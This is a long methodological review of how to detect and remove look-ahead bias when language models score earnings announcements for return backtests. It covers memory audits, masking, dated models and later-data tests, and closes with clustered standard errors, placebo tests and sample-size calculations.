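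Gao and colleagues' proof for their test assumes that recall is unrelated to the real information in the text and to the size of the surprises in returns. This assumption is doubtful for their data, because average recall for headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, an unusually volatile year. They argue that testing on later data helps, because an effect of prominence should at least partly persist after the cutoff.

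The test after the cutoff is too weak to settle this. Recall in 2024 was so close to zero that it barely varied, and the standard error of the extra effect was about 9,600, compared with an estimate of 0.16 before the cutoff. The regression could therefore miss an effect of the original size. In the later calls, these small differences in recall were still correlated with capital spending (t = 2.92), although the model could not have seen the outcomes. That regression controlled for industry effects rather than company effects, so recall may have reflected lasting differences between companies.

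Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, raised the same concern about an earlier version at a conference in May. He suggests removing the part of recall that company size, news volume and past volatility can predict, or comparing events that are similar in these respects. He also suggests repeating the regression with recall for the wrong date or the wrong company. If the extra effect comes from memory of a particular event, only the true company and date should produce it. The June version states its assumptions more fully but reports none of these checks.

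Jingyu He also shows that the test can miss the worst possible leak, which is perfect memorization. If a model has memorized the outcomes perfectly, its forecasts equal them, and regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of one. Unbiased forecasts made without leaked information also give a slope of one. A sample split evenly between the two kinds of forecast would therefore show no extra effect, even though half of it was contaminated. The June version excludes this case by assumption.

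The strongest evidence for memory is that the model recalls the direction of price moves. Prominence can make price moves larger, but a model cannot infer from it whether a stock rose or fell on a given day. Gao and colleagues have therefore shown that the model remembers some outcomes, but not how much of the extra effect comes from those memories. A more direct check, also proposed in the slides, is to score each text with and without the company's name and see whether adding the name moves the score towards the recalled direction.

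### Knowing an outcome and claiming to know it

The recall question relies on the model answering "unknown" when it has no memory of an outcome. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

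Each question offered four values, or three outcomes for a Federal Reserve decision. Some answers are easy to guess because many figures hardly change from one month to the next. The researchers therefore measured knowledge on 1,340 controlled facts, which exclude figures that a model could get right by repeating last month's value. The scoring also gives no advantage to always answering that the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

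GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly. A separate question required it to give an answer and mark the value as known or unknown. It marked only 38% of all the facts as known. Among the controlled facts it marked as unknown, it still answered 61% correctly. For share prices, it marked 5% as known and answered 59% correctly.

A common safeguard is to ask the model whether it knows the outcome of each event and drop the events where it answers yes. With GPT-5, this would leave many events whose outcomes the model had already learned. Researchers estimated that its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. When GPT-5 answered that it did not know a fact, it still got 75% right for facts from before that cutoff, compared with 33% for later facts.

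They then told the models to assume it was the last day of the month before each fact and to answer as they would have then. GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021 as if it were still December 2020, it said it did not know the outcome and chose 55.51, which was correct. A backtest would count that answer as a successful forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims of knowledge rose from 37% to 46% with the date instruction, and its accuracy hardly changed either.

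Adding a date can make the problem worse. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models monthly US economic data and asked for market forecasts, sometimes with a date that was wrong by 66 months. The forecasts tended to follow the false date. Claude Haiku 4.5 made many more bearish forecasts when the date pointed to a crisis, whatever the data showed. All six models from 2026 that Jia tested had this tendency, so a date in the prompt can lead a model to use what it knows about the period.

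### Two results for the same model

Gao et al. and Qian et al. both tested Llama-3.3-70B, but the model's memory seems to end at very different times in the two studies.

| | Recall measure | FinDendro |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the stock or the company's spending go up or down? | Which of these values is correct? |
| Can the model answer "unknown"? | Yes | Not in the test of accuracy |
| What it measures | Willingness to name a direction | Share of correct answers |
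| When it collapses | After December 2023, the stated cutoff | After the second quarter of 2021 |

FinDendro also measured the model's claims of knowledge, which continued until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended. The most likely explanation for the gap between the studies is that the recall measure mostly captured confidence between mid-2021 and the end of 2023. Shah and colleagues' results support this explanation, since every model they tested did worse on revenue for 2021 and 2022 than for the preceding years.

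The questions were not equally hard, however. A model might remember that a stock jumped after its results without remembering the closing price. Gao and colleagues could check this by testing the recalled direction on mid-2021 to 2023 alone. If the recalled direction no longer predicts returns, those years would make a much better placebo than 2024, because measured recall still varies even though the model no longer remembers the outcomes. An extra effect in those years would then suggest that prominence is the cause.

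A model that is confident about an outcome it doesn't know makes a clean forecast look contaminated. GPT-5 shows the opposite error, which is more dangerous for a backtest. A model that knows an outcome but answers "unknown" gets a low recall score, and the researcher may conclude that the forecast is clean. An audit therefore also needs questions that the model must answer.

A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to where its knowledge ends. Jia compared stated cutoffs with measured recall for seven models. Recall ended three to eight months before the stated date for five models, on the date for one and a month after it for another. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish no date. Qian and colleagues recommend starting a backtest after the measured end of knowledge, with a margin for error. But questions reveal only part of what a model has stored, so it is safer to use the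 later of the stated and measured cutoffs. For Llama-3.3-70B, that means starting in 2024 rather than mid-2021.

### Auditing a set of earnings events

These methods can be combined into an audit of a researcher's own announcements:

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the model version, prompts and settings, and turn off web search. Produce the text signal exactly as in the main test. Even the numerical precision at which Jia ran one model changed the results, so an audit of one set-up may not apply to another.

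2. **Ask about the outcome being tested.** For Ostrell's announcement return, give the company's name, its ticker and the reaction day, Wednesday 28 April. Ask whether the shares closed higher or lower than the day before, and allow "unknown". For a test of drift, ask about the whole drift period instead.

3. **Calculate recall.** If the model provides token probabilities, add those for "up" and "down" and check that the three permitted answers cover nearly all the probability. If it doesn't, ask each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets the answers vary, as Jia did. Fourteen answers of "up", two of "down" and four of "unknown" give a recall of 0.80 and a recalled direction of 0.60. This version is coarse. A model that names a direction 5% of the time will answer "unknown" all 20 times in about 36% of cases.

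4. **Ask again without "unknown".** Make the model choose up or down. Average its accuracy on the stocks that rose and its accuracy on those that fell, so that always answering "up" scores 50%. Then offer four possible closing prices for the reaction day, and leave out cases where the previous close is the nearest option.

5. **Find where knowledge ends.** Plot the accuracy from step 4 by quarter. FinDendro places the end at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, is above this threshold:

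   threshold = chance + ½ × (earlier accuracy − chance)

If accuracy used to be 70% and chance is 50%, the threshold is 60%. If accuracy was never clearly above chance, the rule can't be used. Jia found three small models that gave a direction for every period but were right only about half the time.

6. **Test whether memory affects the signal.** Regress the abnormal return on the text signal, recall and their product. Add company size, earlier news volume and past volatility, each on its own and multiplied by the signal. These products allow prices to respond more strongly to news about prominent companies, which the original regression did not.

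7. **Repeat with false events.** Replace each event's recall with the model's recall for the same company on a day without an announcement, and then with its recall for a similar company on the true date. If the extra effect is just as large, it probably comes from prominence.

8. **Interpret the results cautiously.** If the model can recall outcomes, treat good performance on those years as unproven even when step 6 finds nothing, because that regression can miss a perfect leak. Dropping the events with high recall does not make the remaining ones clean. If every check finds nothing, the audit has failed to find a leak, but the model may still know some of the outcomes.

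## Choosing between masking, dated models and tests after the cutoff

An audit can find a leak but cannot remove it. A researcher who finds that a model has memorized outcomes, or cannot rule this out, has four remedies: hide the company's identity from the model, use a model trained only on earlier text, correct the model's answers as it produces them, or test on announcements made after its training ended.

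### Hiding the company's identity

Identity masking removes names, tickers, dates and similar clues from a text before the model reads it. "Ostrell's sales rose to $412.6 million in the first quarter, helped by its new Corvane pump" might become "the company's sales rose in the quarter, helped by a new product". The model can still judge whether the news is good, but it should no longer be able to connect the news with what Ostrell's shares did next. Masking takes few resources and works with closed models and texts of any age.

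Masking can even improve a signal. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin that GPT's sentiment scores could predict returns better when the company's identifiers were removed. The reason is a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the news. For example, a model trained on years of praise for an airline may score a bad quarter too favorably.

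Masking therefore makes a backtest's results worse by removing the memory of outcomes and better by removing the distraction. These effects may cancel out, so unchanged results are not evidence that the original scores were free of look-ahead bias.

Removing a company's name is easier than stopping the model from recognising the company. *Entity Neutering* (Engelberg, Manela and colleagues, 2025) aims to do the latter, according to *Chronologically Consistent Generative AI* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). This is difficult with earnings texts because the figures can identify the company. Suppose a sample covers 4,000 companies over 60 quarters, or 240,000 company-quarters. If sales growth has 200 equally likely values and gross margin has 300, a given pair of values fits about four company-quarters. A third figure with 100 possible values will usually narrow these to one. Real figures are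 less evenly spread, so identifying the company may take more of them, but a press release contains dozens.

A language model may have read the same figures next to the company's name many times, so it could recognize them without searching its training data like a database. Product descriptions are just as revealing. If a masked call mentions record phone sales and growth in an app store, the company is easy to identify.

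A researcher can measure how often the model still recognises a company:

1. Give the masked text to the model that produces the signal, and ask which company and quarter it describes. Do not allow "unknown" as an answer, since the FinDendro results showed that models often know more than they claim.
2. Offer ten companies of similar size from the same sector, so that guessing is right 10% of the time. Do the same for the quarter.
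3. Correct the accuracy for lucky guesses:

   share recognised = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 46% means that the model recognised about 40% of the companies. If the signal uses embeddings, it can be checked by finding the most similar other text for each text and counting how often the two share a company. In a dataset like DEC, with 20 calls from each of 90 companies, about 1% of these pairs would come from the same company by chance.

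A model that recognises the company but not the quarter cannot recall the price reaction to a particular announcement, but it can still favour companies that later did well. Dropping the recognised texts helps, although the remaining sample will probably contain fewer large companies.

More thorough masking also removes more useful information. Without any figures, the text no longer shows whether margins improved a little or a lot. A compromise is to replace amounts with rounded changes, such as "sales rose 7%", and then repeat the recognition test.

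In the study of 10-Qs by Wang, Ji and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's scores were less closely related to returns after masking. The model may have lost useful information, memories of the outcomes, or both. Repeating the comparison on filings from after the cutoff would help to separate them, because the model has no outcomes to remember there:

memory effect = (original − masked, before the cutoff) − (original − masked, after the cutoff)

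Suppose masking lowers the correlation from 0.08 to 0.05 before the cutoff and from 0.06 to 0.05 after it. The drop is 0.02 larger before the cutoff. This difference is the memory effect if masking removes the same amount of information and distraction in both periods and the model can no longer identify the companies.

### Training a model only on earlier text

A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before a cutoff date, so it cannot have memorized later outcomes. Developers train a series of versions, called vintages, with successive cutoffs, and the researcher scores each year's announcements with the vintage whose training text ends the year before. This makes a long backtest possible, but these models are much weaker than the best current ones.

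In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced the ChronoGPT series, which they later trained to follow instructions. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a new model from scratch for each year. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) presented PIT-4B, the largest of the three series, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. The table compares the 2024 versions of all three with Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model about the size of PIT-4B. The last column gives the average score on four standard tests of common sense and basic science.

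| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoffs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens | 1999–2024 | 48% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens per vintage | 2013–2024 | 53% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 2013–2024 | 60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | No date restriction | One version | 73% |

Kelly and colleagues understate how much eliminating look-ahead bias reduces performance when they conclude that the loss is very small. PIT-4B comes within four points of Gemma-3-4B on two of the tests, but on easy science questions it scores 54% against Gemma's 82%. Gemma-3-4B is itself far behind the best models.

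The dated models also have short context windows. PIT-4B and DatedGPT can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly the length of an average press release. A researcher has to split an earnings call into pieces and combine the scores, so the model never processes an executive's prepared remarks together with the answers that qualify them.

Training one DatedGPT vintage takes about 2,000 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip. All three teams have released their models, so most researchers don't need to train their own unless they need a different cutoff or a series trained on financial text.

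Later information can still get into a dated model when developers train it to follow instructions, because modern models wrote many of the available examples. He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept about 425,000 that it rated, with full confidence, as containing only knowledge from before 2000. They then tested their models by having them complete sentences about major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models were right in 76 of 80 cases from before their cutoffs and in none of 76 from after them. This test would catch a serious leak, but not a faint association between a company and its later success.

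Yan and colleagues used a stricter method. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write questions and answers from each year's web pages, and a script rejected any that used words not on the source page, apart from a fixed list of connecting words. A modern model still selected the pages, so hindsight could in principle affect the choice of topics.

A dated language model does not guarantee a clean test if the retriever, which finds relevant passages for the model's input, is undated. In Brini's test, the retriever took each question an analyst had asked on a call and returned three answers from calls in the same quarter. A dated ChronoGPT model then used those answers to predict what the executive had said. Replacing the retriever available at the time with one trained on calls up to 2024 improved the predictions, because the newer retriever found the executive's actual answer more often, in 65.8% of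 cases instead of 63.5%.

### What a gap between two models can show

The difference between a dated model's results and an ordinary model's results on the same texts can be a poor measure of look-ahead bias, and data from Yan and colleagues show why. They had several models label 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. The table shows how much higher the next day's return was, in basis points, when the signal was one standard deviation higher. The headlines cover all kinds of company news, so the figures may differ for earnings announcements.

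| Model | Vintage available at the time | Version trained on later text |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | | 29.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | | 26.9 |

Llama-2-7B beats the dated PIT-4B by 5.7 basis points. Some of that gap may come from memory, but Llama-2-7B is also larger and may interpret headlines better. Gemma-3-4B was also trained on later text, and it did worse than PIT-4B.

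The same problem affects He and colleagues' trading test on headlines from 2007 to 2023. Their dated model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability remains without leakage, but acknowledge that the rest reflects both leakage and language ability. Language ability matters, because the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a ratio of only 0.38 despite being trained on later text.

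A fairer comparison uses two vintages of the same model. Switching to the 2024 vintage raised the effect by 17% for DatedGPT and 10% for the basic PIT-4B. The DatedGPT result is cleaner because all DatedGPT vintages are the same size and were trained on about the same amount of text.

Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT. It comes from this regression:

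r = company effect + date effect + β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + e

Here r is the next day's return, s_f is the label from the vintage available at the time, and s_b is the label from the 2024 vintage. The premium is β₂ multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the labels. But β₂ can be positive without leakage. If two people rate the same headlines and make independent mistakes, a forecast that uses both ratings will beat one that uses either alone, although neither person knows the future. If each person's mistakes have the same variance as the headlines' true tone, β₂ is a third of the tone's true effect. The researcher could measure how much of β₂ arises without leakage by running the regression with two vintages whose training data both ended before the headlines appeared.

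How well a dated model does against a version trained on later text also depends on how the researcher uses it. Kelly and colleagues built portfolios from embeddings of news instead of prompted labels, and the dated models did about as well as the later versions. The portfolio built with the instruction-tuned PIT-4B earned 11.3% a year beyond what its later version's portfolio could explain. But when Yan and colleagues prompted the same model for labels, the later version did better.

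Brini's results for earnings calls fit this pattern. Embeddings from the 2024 vintage did not improve return forecasts for earlier years. Brini's explanation is that a prompted model can reproduce what its training data contained about an outcome, while a regression can use only what the embeddings encode. Dated models are therefore most important for prompted scores. But embeddings are not always safe. In forecasts of the next earnings surprise from text alone, the 2024 vintage raised the rank correlation by 0.013 (t = 3.7).

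### Correcting a model as it answers

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to give a large model an earlier cutoff without retraining it. They train two small models, one on the information to forget and one on the information to retain. At each word, the difference between the small models shows how the forbidden information changes the prediction, and the method subtracts that difference from the large model's prediction:

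corrected logit = large model's logit + α × (retain model's logit − forget model's logit)

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "rise" a logit of 2.0 and "fall" 0.5, which makes the probability of "rise" 82%. The forget model gives them 1.5 and 0, while the retain model gives both 0.5. With α = 1, the corrected logits are both 1.0, and the probability of "rise" falls to 50%. A second version of the method bans the words that the forget model scores highest relative to the retain model.

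Correcting a 27-billion-parameter model with two 4-billion-parameter models adds about 30% to the computing needed for each word. This takes far less computing than training a large dated model, but the researcher needs the large model's logits, which developers of closed models rarely provide in full.

Merchant and Levy tested the method on 41 large acquisitions that Gemma 3 27B had memorized. They split the deals into two sets, trained the small models to remove one of them, and prompted Gemma to name companies the buyer might acquire the following year. Gemma named the real target much less often for deals in the removed set. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed with the logit correction (77.6% against 77.9%) and fell to 75.1% with the ban.

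Merchant and Levy's test is easier than a backtest. They knew which facts about deals they wanted to remove and trained the small models on questions about those deals. They also kept only deals that the 4-billion-parameter model did not already know, because the method works better on those. A researcher running a backtest has to remove everything after a date, including associations that nobody has identified.

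In another test, they asked Gemma to pick airline stocks, and the correction reduced Gemma's bias towards companies that had done well years earlier. Here the small models were meant to forget 2014 to 2016 and retain 2022 to 2024, the opposite of what a backtest needs. Neither test used earnings returns.

The correction can also fail when the small models use a different answer format from the large one, because the difference in logits then reflects formatting instead of knowledge. Anyone using it on earnings texts should repeat the forced-choice recall test on the corrected model. If accuracy is still clearly above chance, some of the memory remains.

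### Testing on later announcements

A model cannot have learned the outcome of an announcement made after its training ended. Testing on later announcements works with any model, needs no masking and keeps the model's full ability. But the period after the cutoff is short, so the results may depend on one set of market conditions.

Some studies use the drop in performance after the cutoff to measure leakage. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

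The market's return was similar in the two periods, but different stocks led it in 2021 and 2024, so a strategy that worked in one year may have failed in the other even if the model's memory played no part. Benhenda's similar test shows how large this effect can be, because it includes trading rules that use no language model. It covers Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla over the same months of 2021 and 2024. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding all five stocks, in percentage points.

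| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large, a commercial dated model | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

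Random trades cannot involve memory, yet their result fell by 10.3 points. The ordinary language models' results fell by more, as leakage would cause. But part of that decline could easily come from the change of year or from luck, since the agents made only six monthly decisions in each period. DeepSeek 3.2's stated cutoff is also July 2024, so the supposedly leak-free period may overlap its training data by up to a month.

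Comparing ordinary and dated models within each period is more convincing, since both are tested on the same market. DeepSeek led Pitinf-Large by 14.7 points in 2021 but trailed it by 8.4 in 2024. However, the models differ in more than their cutoffs, and five technology stocks are too few to support a general conclusion.

Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation by removing events, replacing prices and altering financial indicators in the agents' inputs at 300 points between January 2022 and June 2023. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which they interpret as proof that the agents were reciting memorised answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents favour one action regardless of the input. An agent that chooses "buy" at random 80% of the time, and one other action otherwise, will give the same answer twice in 68% of cases. A fair test would compare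 the agents with a dated model given the same changes.

A researcher can lengthen the clean period by choosing an older model. By the end of November 2026, for example, nearly three years of earnings announcements had come after Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff. A model released this autumn might leave only a few months to test. The older model is weaker, but it can be tested in more than one kind of market.

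Post-cutoff data can still mislead if the researcher already knows the results. Someone who tries 30 prompts on announcements from 2025 and reports the best one has used the outcomes to choose the prompt, even though the model wasn't trained on them. Koijen and Levy warn that automatic prompt optimisation makes the problem worse on older data. An optimiser that rewards accurate forecasts may find the wording that best gets the model to recall what it memorised.

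Live testing prevents both problems. The researcher fixes the model version, the prompt and the scoring rule in advance, then records a timestamped score for each text before the outcome is known. US companies make more than 2,000 earnings announcements a quarter, so Koijen and Levy's live benchmark collects data quickly. But all the announcements in one season share the same market conditions, and the researcher has to wait for the next season to get data from another.

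### Technology that investors did not have

Even a dated model trained on no later text can make an old backtest unrealistic, because it may rely on technology that investors did not have at the time. Koijen and Levy call this technological look-ahead bias. For example, a researcher can now train a transformer, the design behind modern language models, entirely on text from before 2016, but no investor in 2015 could have used it because the design became public only in 2017. The computers and software needed to train today's largest models did not exist until the 2020s.

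Whether this matters depends on the claim. A modern method is a reasonable way to test whether earnings calls in 2015 contained information that prices had missed. But an investor could have earned the backtested profit only if the method had existed at the time. If many investors had used such a model in 2015, their trading would probably have moved prices and reduced the profit. For the same reason, a signal that worked when few investors used language models may stop working once most of them do.

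Masking and inference-time correction do not help with this problem. A live test avoids it because the researcher uses technology that exists on the day of the forecast.

### Matching the remedy to the test

| Situation | Main remedy | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| The test needs a long history | Dated models, with a new vintage each year | Score the same texts with the latest vintage of the same model |
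| The model is closed | Announcements after the cutoff, then a live test | Compare original and masked texts before and after the cutoff |
| Few announcements have come since the cutoff | An older open model with a longer clean period, or dated models | Run the newer model on the few later announcements |
| The text identifies the company even after masking | Dated models or announcements after the cutoff | Measure how often the model recognises the company and quarter |
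| The claim is that investors could trade on the signal | A live test with the method fixed in advance | Repeat it over several earnings seasons |

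## Standard errors, placebo tests and sample size

A test on announcements made after a model's cutoff may cover only a few earnings seasons, which makes it harder to tell skill from luck. The usual guide is the standard error, an estimate of how much a result would vary from one sample to another. For an average of n returns, the textbook formula divides their standard deviation by √n. This formula assumes that earnings announcements are independent of one another, which they are not.

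### Announcements that share the same shocks

Most companies' quarters end on the same dates, so their announcements fall within a few weeks and many have the same reaction day. An interest-rate surprise or a weak forecast from a large chipmaker can push down dozens of these companies' share prices at once. If a model happened to give those companies low scores, one lucky guess would look like dozens of good forecasts.

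When the returns are correlated, the variance of their mean is:

variance of the mean = (s² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) r]

Here s² is the variance of a single return and r is the average correlation between two of them. Suppose 50 companies have the same reaction day and r is 0.02. The bracket equals 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, so the correlation nearly doubles the variance of the mean return and raises its standard error by about 41%. The 50 announcements provide only as much information as about 25 independent ones. At this correlation, one day can't provide more information than 50 independent announcements (1/r), even if 500 companies report.

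Kolari and Pynnönen (2010) found in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns* that even low correlations between stocks' abnormal returns produce many false positives. In an earlier version, *Event-Study Methodology*, they drew 250 random samples of 50 electronics stocks and gave each sample a random event date with no real event. After they removed the market's movement, the average correlation between stocks was only 0.033, but a standard test at the 5% level found an effect in 24.8% of the samples. Correcting for the correlation reduced this to 6.4%.

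The correction worked badly when the event also made returns more volatile, as earnings announcements do. With the variance tripled on the event day, a corrected test that estimated variance from earlier days had a false-positive rate of 28%, compared with 5.6% for a version that estimated it on the event day. The standard error should therefore come from announcement returns rather than returns on ordinary trading days.

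The variance rises further when announcements are spread unevenly across days. If 500 announcements fall evenly on ten days and r is 0.02, the variance is 1.98 times the textbook figure. If 275 of them fall on one day and 25 on each of the other nine, it is 4.2 times the textbook figure.

For a regression slope, what matters is whether the scores are correlated as well as the returns. Petersen (2005), in *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets*, derives a formula for repeated observations of one company that also applies to companies reporting on the same day:

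variance multiplier = 1 + (n − 1) × r_score × r_residual

The residual is the part of the return that the regression does not explain. With 50 companies, a score correlation of 0.10 and a residual correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is only 1.10. But if 20 banks report on the same day, their executives all sound cautious, and the correlations are 0.5 for scores and 0.3 for residuals, the multiplier is 3.85 and the standard error nearly doubles.

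### Calculating standard errors by day

Clustering changes the standard error without changing the estimate. It adds up the errors within each group, or cluster, before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction count as related. Petersen and Thompson (2009), in *Simple Formulas for Standard Errors that Cluster by Both Firm and Time*, give the same formula for clustering in two ways at once:

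variance = variance clustered by company + variance clustered by day − unclustered variance

The unclustered variance is subtracted because both clustered variances include each announcement's own squared error. If the standard errors are 0.011 clustered by company, 0.014 clustered by day and 0.010 without clustering, the combined standard error is about 0.015.

Clustered standard errors need enough clusters to be reliable. In Thompson's simulations, they were reliable with at least 25 companies and 25 time periods. In one of Petersen's simulations, standard errors clustered by time were 27% too small with five periods and 3% too small with 40.

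A second option is to resample whole days. The researcher draws reaction days at random with replacement, keeps every announcement from each day drawn, and recalculates the result. The standard deviation of the results over a thousand or more repetitions is the standard error. This is useful for measures whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a gain in R-squared. Drawing individual announcements instead can make the standard error too small. In a simulation by Petersen with companies as the clusters, the true standard error was 0.0508. Resampling whole companies gave 0.0505, while resampling single observations gave 0.0282.

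The researcher can also treat each day as one observation, by calculating a slope or a within-date rank correlation for each day and testing the average:

t = average daily result / (standard deviation of daily results / √D)

D is the number of days. This method works better than clustering when there are few days, but a day with five companies counts as much as one with 150 unless the researcher sets weights in advance. Like resampling days, it ignores correlation between a company's own announcements. Ignoring it matters little for one-day returns but a lot for volatility.

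Clustering standard errors by day and company is a sensible default for a regression on returns. If different ways of calculating the standard errors give very different answers, a few days crowded with announcements may dominate the result. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports that many methods work poorly when one cluster is much larger than the others, but that jackknife methods, which leave out one cluster at a time, performed well in simulations. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) found that the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly changes the signs of whole clusters' errors, can produce too many false positives when data are unevenly spread.

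Clustering by day is not enough for drift tests because it assumes that returns starting on different days are uncorrelated, while two 60-day returns that start a week apart share 55 trading days. Thompson adds terms for the correlation between nearby periods, but recommends more than 50 periods for this version. Clustering by quarter is simpler but leaves very few clusters in a short sample. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) gives an example with four groups in which a clustered test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time.

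### Placebo tests

A correct standard error formula does not help if the signal measures the wrong thing. A placebo test repeats the analysis in a setting where a valid signal should have no predictive power, or much less than in the real test.

| Placebo | Error it can expose | How to read a failure |
|---|---|---|
| False event dates | Standard errors that are too small, or scores that favour stocks with generally high returns | Too many significant results in both directions point to the standard errors; a positive average points to the choice of stocks |
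| Return before the announcement | A wrong event time, or old news in the text | A strong link with the previous day alone suggests misdating; a link with several weeks of returns suggests old news |
| The company's previous transcript | Company identity and other lasting traits | If the old transcript does nearly as well, little of the result comes from this quarter's news |
| Texts swapped within a sector and day | Sector and date effects | If the result survives, it comes from what the sector had in common that day |

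*Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) shows that tests of one-day returns can give misleadingly significant results on ordinary days. In 2019, the relationship between companies' investment levels and their one-day returns was significant at the 5% level on 49% of all trading days. From 1991 to 2021, size, market-to-book ratio and cash holdings were each significant at the 1% level on up to nearly half of all days. With standard errors clustered by industry, the rates were still as high as 34%.

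Their remedy is to compare the event-day coefficient with those from 199 earlier days. Cohn and colleagues calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the event had no effect, as:

p = share of earlier days whose coefficient is further from the earlier average than the event-day coefficient is

If six of the 199 coefficients are further away, p is 0.03. The study concerns single events that affect all companies at once. An earnings test averages over many days, so its false-positive rate should be lower, but a single season with one dominant theme is similar to the study's setting.

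For earnings, the researcher should move all companies with the same reaction day by the same number of trading days, so that they still share the same shocks. Ostrell and the other companies with a reaction day of 28 April might all move to 7 April. Any company with another earnings announcement near the false date drops out of that run. Rank correlations or t-statistics are better to compare than raw slopes, because returns vary less on ordinary days.

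Even a sound transcript score can correlate with the run-up, so the earnings surprise is a useful comparison. If the score correlates much more strongly with the run-up than the surprise does, the text probably repeats old news. If a score is produced before the run-up, only returns from before the score's date can serve as a placebo.

The previous transcript is also a legitimate input for a forecast, so it is not an error if it predicts well, but the new transcript has to add predictive power when both scores are in the regression. When Zheng shuffled Reddit posts, the R-squared stayed at about 90% of its original value, which shows how a model can fail this kind of test.

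A placebo test that swaps texts between companies needs groups of more than two, because swapping the texts of a pair reverses their order and makes a valid signal appear to predict the opposite. Random reshuffling within larger groups avoids this if some texts may stay where they are. If the main measure already compares companies within each sector and day, reshuffled scores will average zero whatever the signal contains, but the share of reshuffles that exceed the real result still gives a p-value.

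If the prompt includes the company's name and date, the researcher can keep those, swap only the text and run the model again. If the new scores still predict returns, the model must be using the name or the date. The earlier study of 10-Q filings similarly swapped accounting ranks to test whether a model used its numbers.

### How many announcements a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To distinguish an accuracy of p₁ from a base rate of p₀ at the 5% level, they need about this many independent announcements:

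n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Distinguishing a rate of 52% from 50% requires 4,900 announcements. The numerator is 1.40, which divided by the difference of 0.02 gives 70, and 70 squared is 4,900. Koijen and Levy's main sample, from a single season, had 1,849 announcements.

The table also shows the numbers needed if 50 companies report each day and the correctness of their forecasts has a correlation of 0.02. The last column assumes 1,849 announcements a season.

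| True accuracy | Independent announcements | Correlated announcements | Seasons needed if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 38,800 | 21 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,700 | 5.3 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 4,300 | 2.3 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,550 | 0.8 |

Rank correlation also needs a large sample. With 50 companies a day, chance alone gives the daily correlation a standard deviation of about 0.14. Detecting an average of 0.037, which Brini's forecasts reached with text, would take around 117 such days, or 5,850 announcements.

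A model released this autumn may have only one clean season. With the correlation assumed above, a test on that season would detect a true accuracy of 52% only about 23% of the time, so an insignificant result would be weak evidence that the model lacks skill. To be significant, the measured accuracy would have to be at least 53.2%. If the true accuracy is 52%, a significant result would therefore overstate the model's advantage over 50% by at least 60%.

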